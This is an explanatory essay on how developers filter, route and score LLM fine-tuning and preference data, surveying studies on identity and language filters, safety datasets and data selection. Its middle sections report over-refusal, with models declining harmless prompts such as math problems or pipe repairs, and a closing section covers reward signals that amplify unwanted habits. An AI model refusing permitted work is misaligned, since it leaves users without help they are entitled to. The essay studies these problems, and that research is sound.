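Olmo 3 Think was trained on answers from other models, including DeepSeek R1 and the Qwen model QwQ-32B. To encourage the model to stay in English, Ettinger and colleagues removed any answer in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese. They also removed answers that repeated a sentence or paragraph ten or more times, or a phrase 50 or more times. Some models repeat themselves this way even when they go on to reach the correct answer, and the researchers found mass repetition in about 0.1% of QwQ's responses.

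The repetition filter removed less than 0.01% of most datasets, including large ones that QwQ generated. This may be because answers stuck in a loop often reach the length limit before they finish, and an earlier filter had removed unfinished answers.

The Chinese-character filter removed 0.04% of a large reasoning dataset, about 1.1% of WildChat (a collection of real chatbot conversations), and 3.9% of OpenAssistant (another chat dataset). It probably removed many conversations with people who wrote in Chinese, and English reasoning that drifted into Chinese. That loss is acceptable for a model intended for English. Ettinger and colleagues report that the filter removed 5.62% of Aya, a multilingual dataset, but the sizes they give, 98,863 examples before filtering and 98,598 after, imply that all the filters together removed only 0.27%.

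Other filters removed mentions of rival developers and training cut-off dates so that Olmo wouldn't make false claims about itself. Without these filters, a model trained on DeepSeek's answers may say that DeepSeek made it. Ettinger and colleagues also used a topic classifier to remove or reduce simple greetings and requests for images. This resembles the *Self-Instruct* keyword rule, but the classifier's decision depends on the topic of the whole request.

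After training the 7-billion-parameter model and before training the 32-billion-parameter one, the researchers again removed answers that claimed another identity and irrelevant prompts, such as requests for a photo. The dataset shrank by only 0.6% overall, but WildChat lost 8% of its examples and CoCoNot lost 7%. CoCoNot teaches models when not to comply with a request, including when the request is incomplete or beyond their abilities. The counts don't show which examples were removed, but a filter for image requests could easily remove examples of a model explaining that it can't make images.

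In the preference data, Ettinger and colleagues applied the topic and identity filters only to the chosen answer in each pair. They reasoned that a bad rejected answer may be a useful contrast. If the rejected answer claims to be Qwen and the chosen one doesn't, training pushes the model away from that claim, so the filter may have a stronger effect in preference training than in ordinary fine-tuning.

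### What these rules could catch and miss

The examples in this table are hypothetical, and some depend on details of the patterns that the developers don't give.

| Rule | Good text it could remove | Bad text it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano: "our nation", "our party", "our values" | a campaign speech that a user requested; "substitute our values into the formula" | a one-sided account of a border dispute in the third person |
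| Nemotron 3 Nano: repeated runs of words | a proof that checks many cases in the same wording | reasoning that keeps returning to one idea in new words |
| Olmo 3: at least 5% Chinese characters | a Chinese vocabulary list; an answer in Japanese, which shares many characters | reasoning that drifts into Russian |
| Olmo 3: a sentence repeated 10 times or a phrase 50 times | song lyrics with a constant refrain | a sentence repeated nine times |
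| Olmo 3: other developers' names and cut-off dates | a history of OpenAI; a warning that the model's information may be out of date | a teacher's mannerisms without its name |

For Nemotron 3 Nano, false positives may matter less than misses. "Our values" is an ordinary phrase in math and programming, and a carelessly written pattern would also match "your values". But wrongly removing one example in 1,000, or about 18,000 out of 18 million, would have little effect on the model unless most of them were of one rare kind, such as political speeches. Misses are more worrying because NVIDIA was concerned about text that *implicitly* takes a side, and such text often contains no telltale phrase.

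Olmo 3's 5% rule is biased against short answers, whereas C4's single-match rule is biased against long documents. A few Chinese characters make up a larger share of a short answer, so a one-line answer giving the Chinese for "thank you" could exceed the limit, unless the filter also counts the English reasoning before it. An answer of 40,000 characters could contain 1,900 Chinese characters, more than a page of text, and still pass.

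Developers rarely measure how much gets past a phrase filter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports one such measurement, from an experiment in which small models learned from teachers that preferred a particular animal. The researchers removed text containing the animal's name or associated words, then had a larger model read what remained. It found references to the animal in 0.29% of the texts, compared with 0.09% when the teacher had no such preference. So roughly one text in 500 still referred to the animal because of the teacher's preference. A filter for nationalism would probably miss more, because an animal is easier to filter for, with a name and a fairly small set of related words.

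### Which filters the developers tested

Neither NVIDIA nor the Olmo team reports comparing models trained with and without these phrase and character rules. Ettinger and colleagues wrote questions to "vibe test" the effects of their filtering, and say that filtering by topic improved the model's behavior qualitatively. They also ran controlled comparisons of whole datasets, for example by adding Aya or the safety data to a small base mix, but these don't isolate the effect of the filters.

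NVIDIA did test a different filter, on web pages it had translated into English for pretraining. Its quality classifiers had given high scores to some uninformative pages, such as ads, so it used a language model to filter the pages again. This removed about 10.6% of the tokens, and an internal ablation showed slightly better benchmark results. But a phrase rule that removes a tiny share of the data may have effects too small to show up on a general benchmark. A targeted test, such as a set of questions about territorial disputes for Nemotron 3 Nano, would be more informative.

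Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, also tested some of their filters but not others. They fine-tuned Qwen models on records of an AI agent working at a computer's command line. They removed answers in which the teacher model revealed its identity. They also removed any answer containing Chinese characters, a stricter rule than the Olmo team's. The second rule would remove a good example of fixing a program that garbles Chinese file names. They report no separate test of either rule.

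They did test removing unsuccessful work. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model scored on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, after training on different selections of their synthetic examples. Each score has a margin of error of about two points.

| Training examples | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% |
| Only those where the agent finished | 104,603 | 6.7% |
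| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% |
| All that were built from a list of skills | 139,841 | 12.4% |
| All that were adapted from existing problems | 124,366 | 6.2% |

Keeping only successful attempts more than halved the score. Pi and colleagues suggest that failed attempts are useful because they show realistic errors and how to recover from them, and that strict filtering discards too much data. If so, deleting every example that looks bad can remove something the model needs. The same concern applies to deleting apologetic answers that ask for missing information.

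But the last two rows suggest another explanation. The skill-based examples alone did as well as the full set, so roughly halving the data needn't lower the score. The examples adapted from existing problems did much worse, although there were nearly as many of them. If the agent failed more often on the skill-based tasks, the filters would have removed more of the most useful examples, and the score would have fallen even if the model learned nothing from failed attempts. Training on a randomly reduced set with the same mix of tasks as the filtered set would help separate these explanations, but Pi and colleagues didn't do this.

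## Sorting prompts into safety data, and why models refuse harmless requests

Developers delete some refusals from instruction data, as with the WizardLM filter, but they also add refusals on purpose. To make safety data, they collect prompts they consider harmful, often label them by category, and pair them with refusals. Misrouting happens when a harmless prompt ends up in this collection.

Many of the prompts come from red teaming, in which people or other models try to get a chatbot to produce something harmful. *BeaverTails* (2023) provides over 330,000 question-answer pairs, built from more than 16,000 red-teaming prompts and labeled for 14 categories of harm. The labels apply to the question and answer together, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer can count as harmless, a distinction that a rule sorting prompts alone can't make.

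In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built an early public safety dataset for fine-tuning. They drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's public red-teaming dataset and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of them refusals. GPT-3.5 also rewrote the questions as instructions, so "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide.

These prompts counted as unsafe because they came from a red-teaming collection, and no classifier judged them individually. Bianchi and colleagues show one training pair that starts from "What's the worst insult?" and ends in a refusal, though a parent or a novelist could have good reasons to ask. Rewriting a prompt can also change what it asks for. The instructions to GPT-3.5 included an example that turned "Is drinking cool?" into "List reasons why drinking is cool", which changes an open question into a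 request to promote drinking.

### Harmless prompts in red-teaming data

The best-documented misrouting is in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited. For the "helpful" part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the "harmless" part, about 27% of the data, they tried to provoke harmful responses and marked the more harmful of the two, without being given a definition of harm.

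Some prompts meant to be provocative were innocent. One asked what you would write if you were eating alphabet soup, and another asked whether time flows only forward. When the auditors grouped the prompts by topic, one of the ten groups consisted of irrelevant prompts like these. These examples prove that some prompts were misrouted, but not how often it happened.

The dataset pairs these prompts with whichever response the crowdworkers preferred, which wasn't necessarily a refusal. The auditors read about 4,200 of the preferred responses in the harmless part. Only 11.8% declined or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

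A model trained on such data may learn to be evasive. Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7B-Chat, whose training mix included this dataset, and found that it often responded to malicious requests by saying it didn't understand the question. They also note that Anthropic had advised against training chatbots directly on these data.

The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" are also more common in the harmless part of the dataset, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues trained older models on the data and found that the models refused harmless prompts about some demographic groups more often than others. Uneven safety data may explain part of this gap, though the models could also have learned some of these associations in pretraining. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also compares refusals across racial, religious, gender and disability groups,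 and reports gaps that don't show up in average toxicity scores.

The errors in both Anthropic collections came from treating everything a red-teamer wrote as an attack. A keyword rule or topic classifier could easily make similar errors, but no published audit appears to trace refusals in a released safety dataset to such a rule or classifier.

### How a word becomes a cue for refusal

A model can learn to refuse harmless prompts even if every label in its training data is correct. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 9,500 ordinary prompts with answers and 460 harmful prompts with refusals, and none of these prompts contain the word "kill". The developer also has 160 prompts that do, of which 40 are harmful and 120 are harmless questions about things like killing weeds or a Python process. The table shows three ways to handle the harmless ones.

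| What happens to the 120 harmless "kill" prompts | "Kill" prompts answered | "Kill" prompts refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer includes them with normal answers | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| The developer leaves them out | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| A keyword rule sends them to the safety data | 0 | 160 | 100% |

In the second row, all the labels are correct, but "kill" still predicts refusal perfectly, so the model can reduce its training error by relying on the word. The third row has the same percentage but is worse, because the model also trains on refusing to stop a Python process, so it can't use the rest of the sentence to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

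Adding harmless examples that contain "kill" weakens the link between the word and refusal but doesn't remove it. In the first row, the training data has refusals for 25% of prompts with "kill" and 4.6% of the others. Lowering the rate for "kill" to 4.6% would take about 826 harmless examples. Fewer may be enough, because a language model processes the whole prompt and already distinguishes a process from a person. Experiments are needed to measure how much it relies on the word.

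### Measuring false refusals

In one of the first such experiments, Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general examples mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. A few hundred safety examples made the model much safer without noticeably reducing its performance on standard tests. But with 2,000, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The researchers suspected that the training set contained too few harmless prompts that looked harmful, the problem in the second row of the table.

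The 50 prompts came from an early version of XSTest, now a standard benchmark of pseudo-harmful prompts. It covers words with two meanings, figures of speech such as "kill time", and safe targets, as in killing weeds. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared XSTest with later benchmarks by running the same models on each.

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
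| XSTest | 250 | 12.1% |
| OKTest | 350 | 19.8% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | 40.5% |

FalseReject's rate is high partly because it includes only prompts that at least one model refused. These rates don't measure how often ordinary users encounter false refusals, because every benchmark consists of prompts chosen to look harmful.

Scores also depend on how researchers recognize a refusal. Some search for phrases like "I'm sorry", which misses a polite response that doesn't answer the question. Others use an LLM judge, whose instructions may be strict or lenient. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

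### Training without the apology

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked which part of a safety response causes false refusals. A typical response opens with a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", then gives a rationale that explains the danger. They trained models on the refusal statement alone, the rationale alone, or both.

Kim and Kim took their safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) counts 2,483 examples in the released set, while Kim and Kim count 2,163 and say they dropped prompts unrelated to safety. If that explains the whole difference, about 13% of the released prompts had nothing to do with safety. Some of those prompts may have had ordinary answers, so 13% isn't a misrouting rate. Because Kim and Kim removed the unrelated prompts, misrouting probably can't explain much of what they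 found.

They fine-tuned four base models, which had no earlier safety training, on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The table shows how often the models complied with the safe prompts in XSTest and the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct.

| Model | Safe prompts, statement and rationale | Safe prompts, rationale only | Harmful prompts, statement and rationale | Harmful prompts, rationale only |
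|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 75% | 0% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 68% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 65% | 2% | 3% |

Removing the statement raised compliance with safe prompts by 24 to 32 points. Compliance with harmful prompts rose less, by at most six points on MaliciousInstruct and three on AdvBench. On four benchmarks that include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), the rationale-only models were on average about one point safer. Average scores on six general tests changed by no more than 1.3 points.

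The judge for safe prompts counted a response as a refusal if it contained any apology or ethical warning, even if the answer followed. A model trained to open with an apology would score badly even if it then helped the user, so some of the gap could reflect apologetic wording more than withheld help.

Another experiment by Kim and Kim suggests that this is a minor part of it. They replaced the refusal statement before every rationale with "Thank you for asking!" Llama's compliance with safe prompts still fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase is neither an apology nor a warning. When the user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, this model's response was a thank-you and advice to call a plumber, while the rationale-only model's response explained how to use epoxy putty.

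The likely reason is that the fixed opening appears only in safety examples. A model's first words depend only on the prompt, and using the same opening in every safety response gives the model an easy way to sort prompts into two groups. Rationales, by contrast, begin in many different ways. Moving the refusal statement to the end of the response raised Llama's compliance to 60%, and using 15 different statements instead of a fixed one raised it to 55%. But varying the statement did not raise Gemma's compliance, and it increased Mistral's compliance with AdvBench's harmful prompts from 1% to 10%.

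Kim and Kim also tested which words the models relied on by blanking out one word of a prompt at a time and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about the first word of its response changed. They checked the results for 79 XSTest prompts by hand. The Llama model trained on both parts reacted mainly to a risky word in 61% of cases and to a word with little meaning in another 30%. The rationale-only model reacted to meaningful parts of the request in 99% of cases.

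Llama did slightly better (74%) when trained on only the first sentence of each rationale, so length doesn't explain the result. The rationale's content does matter, with compliance at 80% when it named the requested action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and 66% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior". This fits the idea that an explanation helps a model learn what was wrong with a request.

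Training on refusal statements made models refuse more safe prompts as the amount of safety data grew. When Kim and Kim increased the safety examples from 256 to 2,048, the Llama model trained only on refusal statements went from complying with 48% of safe prompts to 16%. The Llama model trained only on rationales barely changed, though the Qwen version dropped from 65% to 54%. The problem also appeared in the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which complied with 50% of safe prompts after training on both statements and rationales, and 75% after training on rationales alone.

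### Attaching refusals to a single word

To test whether models can learn to associate refusal statements with a particular word, Kim and Kim chose five words common in harmful prompts ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot"). They made five versions of the same 256 harmful training examples. In each version, they added refusal statements only to the roughly 51 responses whose prompts contained one of the words, and left the other responses as rationales. They tested the models on 50 new harmless prompts for each word.

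The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The third column averages the four models whose refusal statements were attached to other words.

| Word in the harmless prompt | Compliance, no refusal statements | Compliance, statements on other words | Compliance, statements on this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 83% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 66% | 52% |
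| shoot | 88% | 89% | 72% |

With only 50 prompts per word, a drop of six percentage points is three prompts. But in all 20 combinations of model and word, the version with refusal statements on that word had the lowest compliance or tied for it. Average compliance was 69% without refusal statements, 63% with statements on other words and 52% with statements on the tested word.

The effect sometimes extended beyond the chosen word. Llama's compliance with harmless "money" prompts fell from 60% to 42% when the refusal statements were about another word, whichever word that was, and only six points further when they were about "money". Most of the drop therefore came from having refusal statements in the data at all.

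This is strong evidence that about 50 examples can turn an ordinary word into a cue for refusal, even when all are correctly labeled. But the experiment didn't test the effect of misrouting harmless prompts, because all 256 training prompts were harmful. Every response declined in some way, so the versions differed only in which responses included the stock phrase. A keyword rule that sent harmless prompts to the safety data would change which prompts the model learns to decline, and the effect could be larger.

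### Refusal triggers

Longer parts of a prompt can cue a refusal, as single words can. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what remains of a harmful prompt once the harm is removed. They had GPT-4o turn a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". They call the harmless parts that remain refusal triggers, because those parts had also appeared alongside a refusal in training.

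Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 modified to rarely refuse requests refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts. After fine-tuning on only the original harmful prompts and refusals, it refused every cleaned-up prompt. When refusals had 20% of the weight in training and ordinary examples had 80%, it refused 71%. Rewriting the cleaned-up prompts to have less in common with the originals reduced this to 45%.

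Xue and colleagues then used the triggers as training data, pairing 248 harmless prompts of this kind with helpful answers. They compared this with training on about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset. These are the results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat (Koala), refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
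| School math (GSM8K), refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard pseudo-harmful prompts (OR-Bench), refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench), not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The few matched examples worked far better than the many general ones. Looser rewrites of the same prompts pushed refusals of ordinary chat back up to between 55% and 60%, so a better style of answer doesn't explain the difference. Harmless examples seem to help most when they closely resemble the harmful prompts in the training set.

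However, a model that refuses 96% of math problems has had unusually strong refusal training. Kim and Kim's Llama models still solved more than half of the same math benchmark after fine-tuning on only 1,024 general examples. The table is therefore better evidence that matching helps than of how severe false refusals usually are. Xue and colleagues also used keywords to detect refusals, so their figures may miss indirect ones.

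Matching reduces safety, and the reduction was larger with reinforcement learning than with fine-tuning. Refusals on one set of harmless prompts fell from 67% to 18%, but the share of SORRY-Bench's harmful prompts that the model didn't refuse rose from 8% to 25%. A developer of a public chatbot might not accept that tradeoff.

### Teaching models to tell lookalikes apart

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked refusals during safety training and found that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts that resemble them rose together. Their explanation is that each training step changes the model's parameters, so if two prompts depend on those parameters in similar ways, learning to refuse one makes the model more likely to refuse the other. By their measure, harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes were very similar before safety training, and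 ordinary fine-tuning barely changed that similarity.

They therefore added a step called contrastive refinement before standard safety fine-tuning. It adjusts the earlier layers of the model so that its internal representations of 500 harmful prompts move away from those of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

This raised Llama 3 8B's compliance with OR-Bench's harmless prompts from 59% to 85% and lowered its share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 93% to 91%. General ability declined more noticeably. Accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%, and an LLM judge preferred the new model's answers to the standard model's only 46% of the time.

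Lu and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of adding XSTest's harmless prompts to the fine-tuning data. This raised compliance on OR-Bench from 34% to 53% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it did not help Llama and slightly lowered compliance for a smaller Qwen model. XSTest's prompts share risky words with harmful prompts, but unlike those of Xue and colleagues, they were not written to match the particular harmful prompts in the training set, which may be why they helped less.

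A contrastive method also depends on correct labels. The 500 harmful prompts were a random sample from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. If the sample included prompts like the alphabet-soup question, the model would have learned to group them with the dangerous ones.

*FalseReject* was an attempt to supply lookalikes on a larger scale. One language model wrote prompts that sounded dangerous but had a harmless purpose, and another judged whether they were really unsafe. If at least one of several test models refused a prompt, the prompt went to a final check for inclusion. The resulting prompts cover 44 categories. For the 15,000 training prompts, a language model wrote answers that separate safe from unsafe readings of the request, help with the safe ones and warn about the unsafe ones.

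Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. The model trained on only the general examples already handled nearly all the harmful test prompts safely. Adding the FalseReject examples raised the share of useful responses from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's own test set, and from 45% to 65% on a hard subset of OR-Bench. Safety and general ability stayed about the same or improved slightly.

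The improvement on OR-Bench is more informative because FalseReject's test prompts came from the same process as its training prompts. The scoring also counted partial help as useful. A user who asks a simple question and gets two paragraphs about possible misuse may find the answer poor, though it's better than a refusal.

### Commercial models and keyword-sorted data

The models in these training experiments had at most 72 billion parameters and went through far less post-training than a commercial chatbot. The official chat version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% of XSTest's safe prompts under Kim and Kim's strict judge, and with 4 to 7% of harmful prompts. Their own fine-tuned versions complied with 39% of the safe prompts after training on both parts. The best version, trained on rationales that named the requested action, complied with 80%. A full training process can evidently correct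 many of the errors that a small safety set introduces, perhaps in part because later preference pairs can reward helpful answers. Meta hasn't published enough of its data to show which step made the difference.

Larger and more capable models sometimes refuse more than smaller ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models in 2025, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully complied with fewer than half of the FalseReject test prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 88%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 78% and the 405-billion-parameter version with 56%. These differences probably reflect each developer's safety training more than the models' ability to understand the prompts. Current frontier models may behave differently, and outsiders can't inspect how their developers sorted the training prompts.

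None of these studies measured, even in small models, the effect of using a keyword rule to decide which prompts get refusals. A direct test would sort one pool of prompts twice, once with the rule and once with careful human labels, and train otherwise identical models on the results. If the model trained on the keyword-sorted prompts refused more harmless prompts containing the listed words, but no more of the harmless prompts without them, the rule would be the likely cause.

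## Scoring answers by length, ratings and reward signals

Phrase filters and topic classifiers sort fine-tuning examples by their wording. Developers also score answers by length, a rating from an LLM judge, or the output of a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. They keep the highest-scoring answers as fine-tuning data. For preference data, they score several answers to the same prompt and label a high-scoring one "chosen" and a lower-scoring one "rejected".

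Any such score also favors traits that tend to accompany the quality developers want to measure. If accurate answers are often long, a rating for accuracy partly selects for length, and a model trained on the top-rated answers may learn to write longer answers without becoming more accurate.

### Ratings and length

The Alpaca dataset has 52,002 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, many of them wrong or irrelevant. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li et al., 2023) used ChatGPT to rate each example's accuracy from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. LLaMA models fine-tuned on these gave better answers than models fine-tuned on the whole dataset, according to GPT-4. Three human readers also preferred the filtered model more often, on 63 of 160 prompts compared with 33 for the full-data model. The filtered models also beat models trained on 9,000 random examples, so the ratings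 contained useful information.

But filtering by rating removed more examples from some subjects than from others. Chen and colleagues identified 718 programming examples by searching for keywords such as "Java", and found that the filter had removed 88% of them, compared with 82% of all examples. This left 85 programming examples, whereas removing them at the overall rate would have left about 127. The filtered model showed no advantage in coding, which the researchers attribute to this loss.

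The ratings were also coarse. ChatGPT scored in steps of half a point, and lowering the cut-off from 4.5 to 4 increased the selection from 9,000 examples to 39,000. More than half the dataset therefore scored exactly 4, and the ratings gave no way to rank those examples against each other.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tried a much simpler rule, keeping Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on them beat one fine-tuned on the 1,000 highest-rated examples. It also beat a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had picked or written by hand, winning 46% of comparisons and losing 28%. Most of the longest answers were rated only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them. Both scores could improve a model, even though they mostly selected different examples.

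LLM judges tend to favor long answers, which could have produced this result. Zhao and colleagues found that the LIMA model's answers were about as long as those of the model that beat it. They also asked people to ignore length and compare the long-answer model with one trained on all of Alpaca, and the long-answer model was preferred 71% of the time. Length bias probably doesn't fully explain the result, although people told to ignore length may still be swayed by it.

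### Comparisons with random selection

These studies selected small sets from small pools. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested scores that a model computes without help from a stronger one. It used two much larger datasets, one with over a million examples. Almost none of the methods clearly beat random selection. Choosing long examples gave more stable gains, especially for weaker base models.

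Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, ran a broader comparison. They chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and again from the full pool of 5.8 million, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection. The table shows the average score on seven tests, then the scores on two individual tests for the larger pool. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge to compare chat answers, and SQuAD requires short answers taken from a passage.

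| How the examples were chosen | Average, small pool | Average, large pool | AlpacaEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 15.1 | 83.6 |
| At random, evenly across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 29.0 | 78.0 |
| Hardest for the model to predict | 34.2 | 30.4 | 2.5 | 74.4 |
| Highest IFD score | 38.7 | 35.8 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 88.5 |

IFD stands for "instruction-following difficulty". It is the model's average error in predicting the answer when it has the question, divided by its error when it doesn't:

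IFD = error(answer | question) / error(answer)

A high score means that the question does little to help predict the answer. Suppose that seeing a passage and a question lowers the error on a one-word answer from 8 to 0.2, while seeing an essay prompt lowers the error on the essay from 2.5 to 2.2. The scores are 0.025 and 0.88, so a developer who keeps the highest scores keeps the essay and drops the one-word answer. This probably explains why IFD tripled the AlpacaEval score while cutting the SQuAD score almost in half, a loss that a developer who ran only the chat test would miss.

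The two weakest scores did worse with more data to choose from. Picking 10,000 examples keeps the top 5% of the small pool but only the top 0.2% of the large one. Stricter selection makes a score's flaws matter more, as with quality scores for web pages.

RDS+, the best method, uses the model's internal representations to find examples that resemble a few samples of the developer's target task, rather than measuring quality in general. It still beat random selection when Ivison and colleagues used it to choose a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) also reports that a method aimed at particular target data beat random selection, though only slightly when the target data and the training pool came from the same source. Scores that measure relevance to a stated goal have a better record than scores meant to measure quality.

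Some general scores beat random selection on small datasets. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports this for Alpaca, as Chen and colleagues had. This is probably because Alpaca's examples all come from one source and many have bad answers, so a score can help by finding the errors. In a large mixed pool, a score may mostly separate one kind of task from another. In an experiment in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026), the 1,000 examples with the highest estimated influence on the model were all school math problems, although random draws from the same pool were about half general instructions.

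### Length hidden in other scores

Length affects many scores that seem to measure something else. *MIRA* (2026) examined several scorers on midtraining data and found that perplexity falls sharply as texts get longer. Another common score, for resemblance to a target collection, stays high for short texts and drops steeply for very long ones.

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate length from other qualities. They sorted two instruction datasets by each of four scores, cut each ranking into three bins with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned two models on every bin. The ratio of answer length to prompt length was the most reliable predictor of low error.

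A score for how closely an answer matches its prompt in meaning also worked well on one dataset, but on the other, FLAN, the middle bin did best. About half of FLAN's examples with the highest length ratios were in that bin. When Necula and colleagues removed those examples and sorted the rest again, the middle bin lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the closest match in meaning barely changed the results for the length ratio.

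The length ratio may work partly because it selects examples with a larger share of answer tokens, and fine-tuning teaches a model mainly through those tokens. The bins were equal only in total tokens. A million tokens of examples contain 500,000 answer tokens if the answers are as long as the prompts, but only 100,000 if they are a ninth as long. Necula and colleagues also ran each setting only once, had no random baseline, and found much smaller differences when an LLM judge scored the models' answers.

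### Turning scores into preferences

UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains four model-written answers to each prompt, each scored by GPT-4. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the common two-answer version labels the answer with the highest overall score "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, "rejected". *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar recipe for Tulu 3, a set of chat models from the Allen Institute, in which GPT-4o scored the answers.

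Picking the highest-scoring answer makes some scoring errors very harmful. If four answers deserve scores of 7, 6, 5 and 1, and a fault turns the 1 into a 10, the worst answer becomes the one to imitate. The data-annotation company Argilla found errors of this kind in UltraFeedback when it sorted the chosen answers by score and saw that some with a perfect 10 had highly negative written critiques. Argilla confirmed hundreds of cases and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, but didn't explain the cause in its announcement.

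While working to correct faulty scores in UltraFeedback, Argilla relabeled the dataset using the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. This changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases. UltraFeedback has tens of thousands of prompts, and the faulty scores were too few to explain most of the changes. The original scores and the averaged ratings must therefore often have favored different answers even when both methods worked as intended.

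Argilla then trained a model that differed from an existing one, Zephyr, only in its preference data. The new model won 91.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, while Zephyr won 90.6%. On another chat test, the new model scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34. So changing half of the chosen answers barely affected these results. Either most of the replaced answers were about as good as the new ones, or the tests weren't sensitive to the difference.

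Whether a label is right can also depend on what the developer values. *Helpful or Safe?* describes rescoring 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the original labels 73% and 75% of the time, but a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45% of the time, slightly below chance. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing pairs on which an independent reward model disagreed with the labels improved scores on almost all benchmarks. That is good evidence that some labels were noisy, but this filtering could also remove pairs in which the safer answer was chosen.

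Human ratings have similar problems. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that a refusal lowered people's overall scores more than any other kind of error, and much more than a factual mistake. Training on such scores could teach a model to avoid refusals more strongly than factual mistakes.

### When a score becomes a reward

A data filter acts on existing texts, and a developer can count its mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The model can therefore drift toward anything the signal scores highly, including habits that were rare in its original data. Preference training on fixed pairs falls between the two because the answers don't change, but the model learns from the contrast within each pair.

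Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model, *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* with probability

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. If answers containing a particular word earn an extra reward δ compared with otherwise similar answers, training multiplies the odds of using the word by exp(δ/β). A bonus of 0.7β roughly doubles the odds. A word that appears in one answer in 1,000 would then appear in about one in 500, which nobody might notice. But if the developer repeated the process five times, starting each round from the previous model, the word would appear in about 3% of answers.

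As with crude filters, developers using reward signals should look for traits that happen to accompany the one they want, and should check results separately for different topics and kinds of prompt. Counting false positives is less useful for rewards than for filters, because a reward can score most answers correctly and still have a slight bias that training amplifies. A learned reward is also harder to inspect than a word list, because a developer can't find out which words it favors by reading the model's parameters.

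### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward with this kind of bias. The instructions for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality called for playful language and a mentor who didn't take weighty subjects too seriously. OpenAI trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage this style, but unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures.

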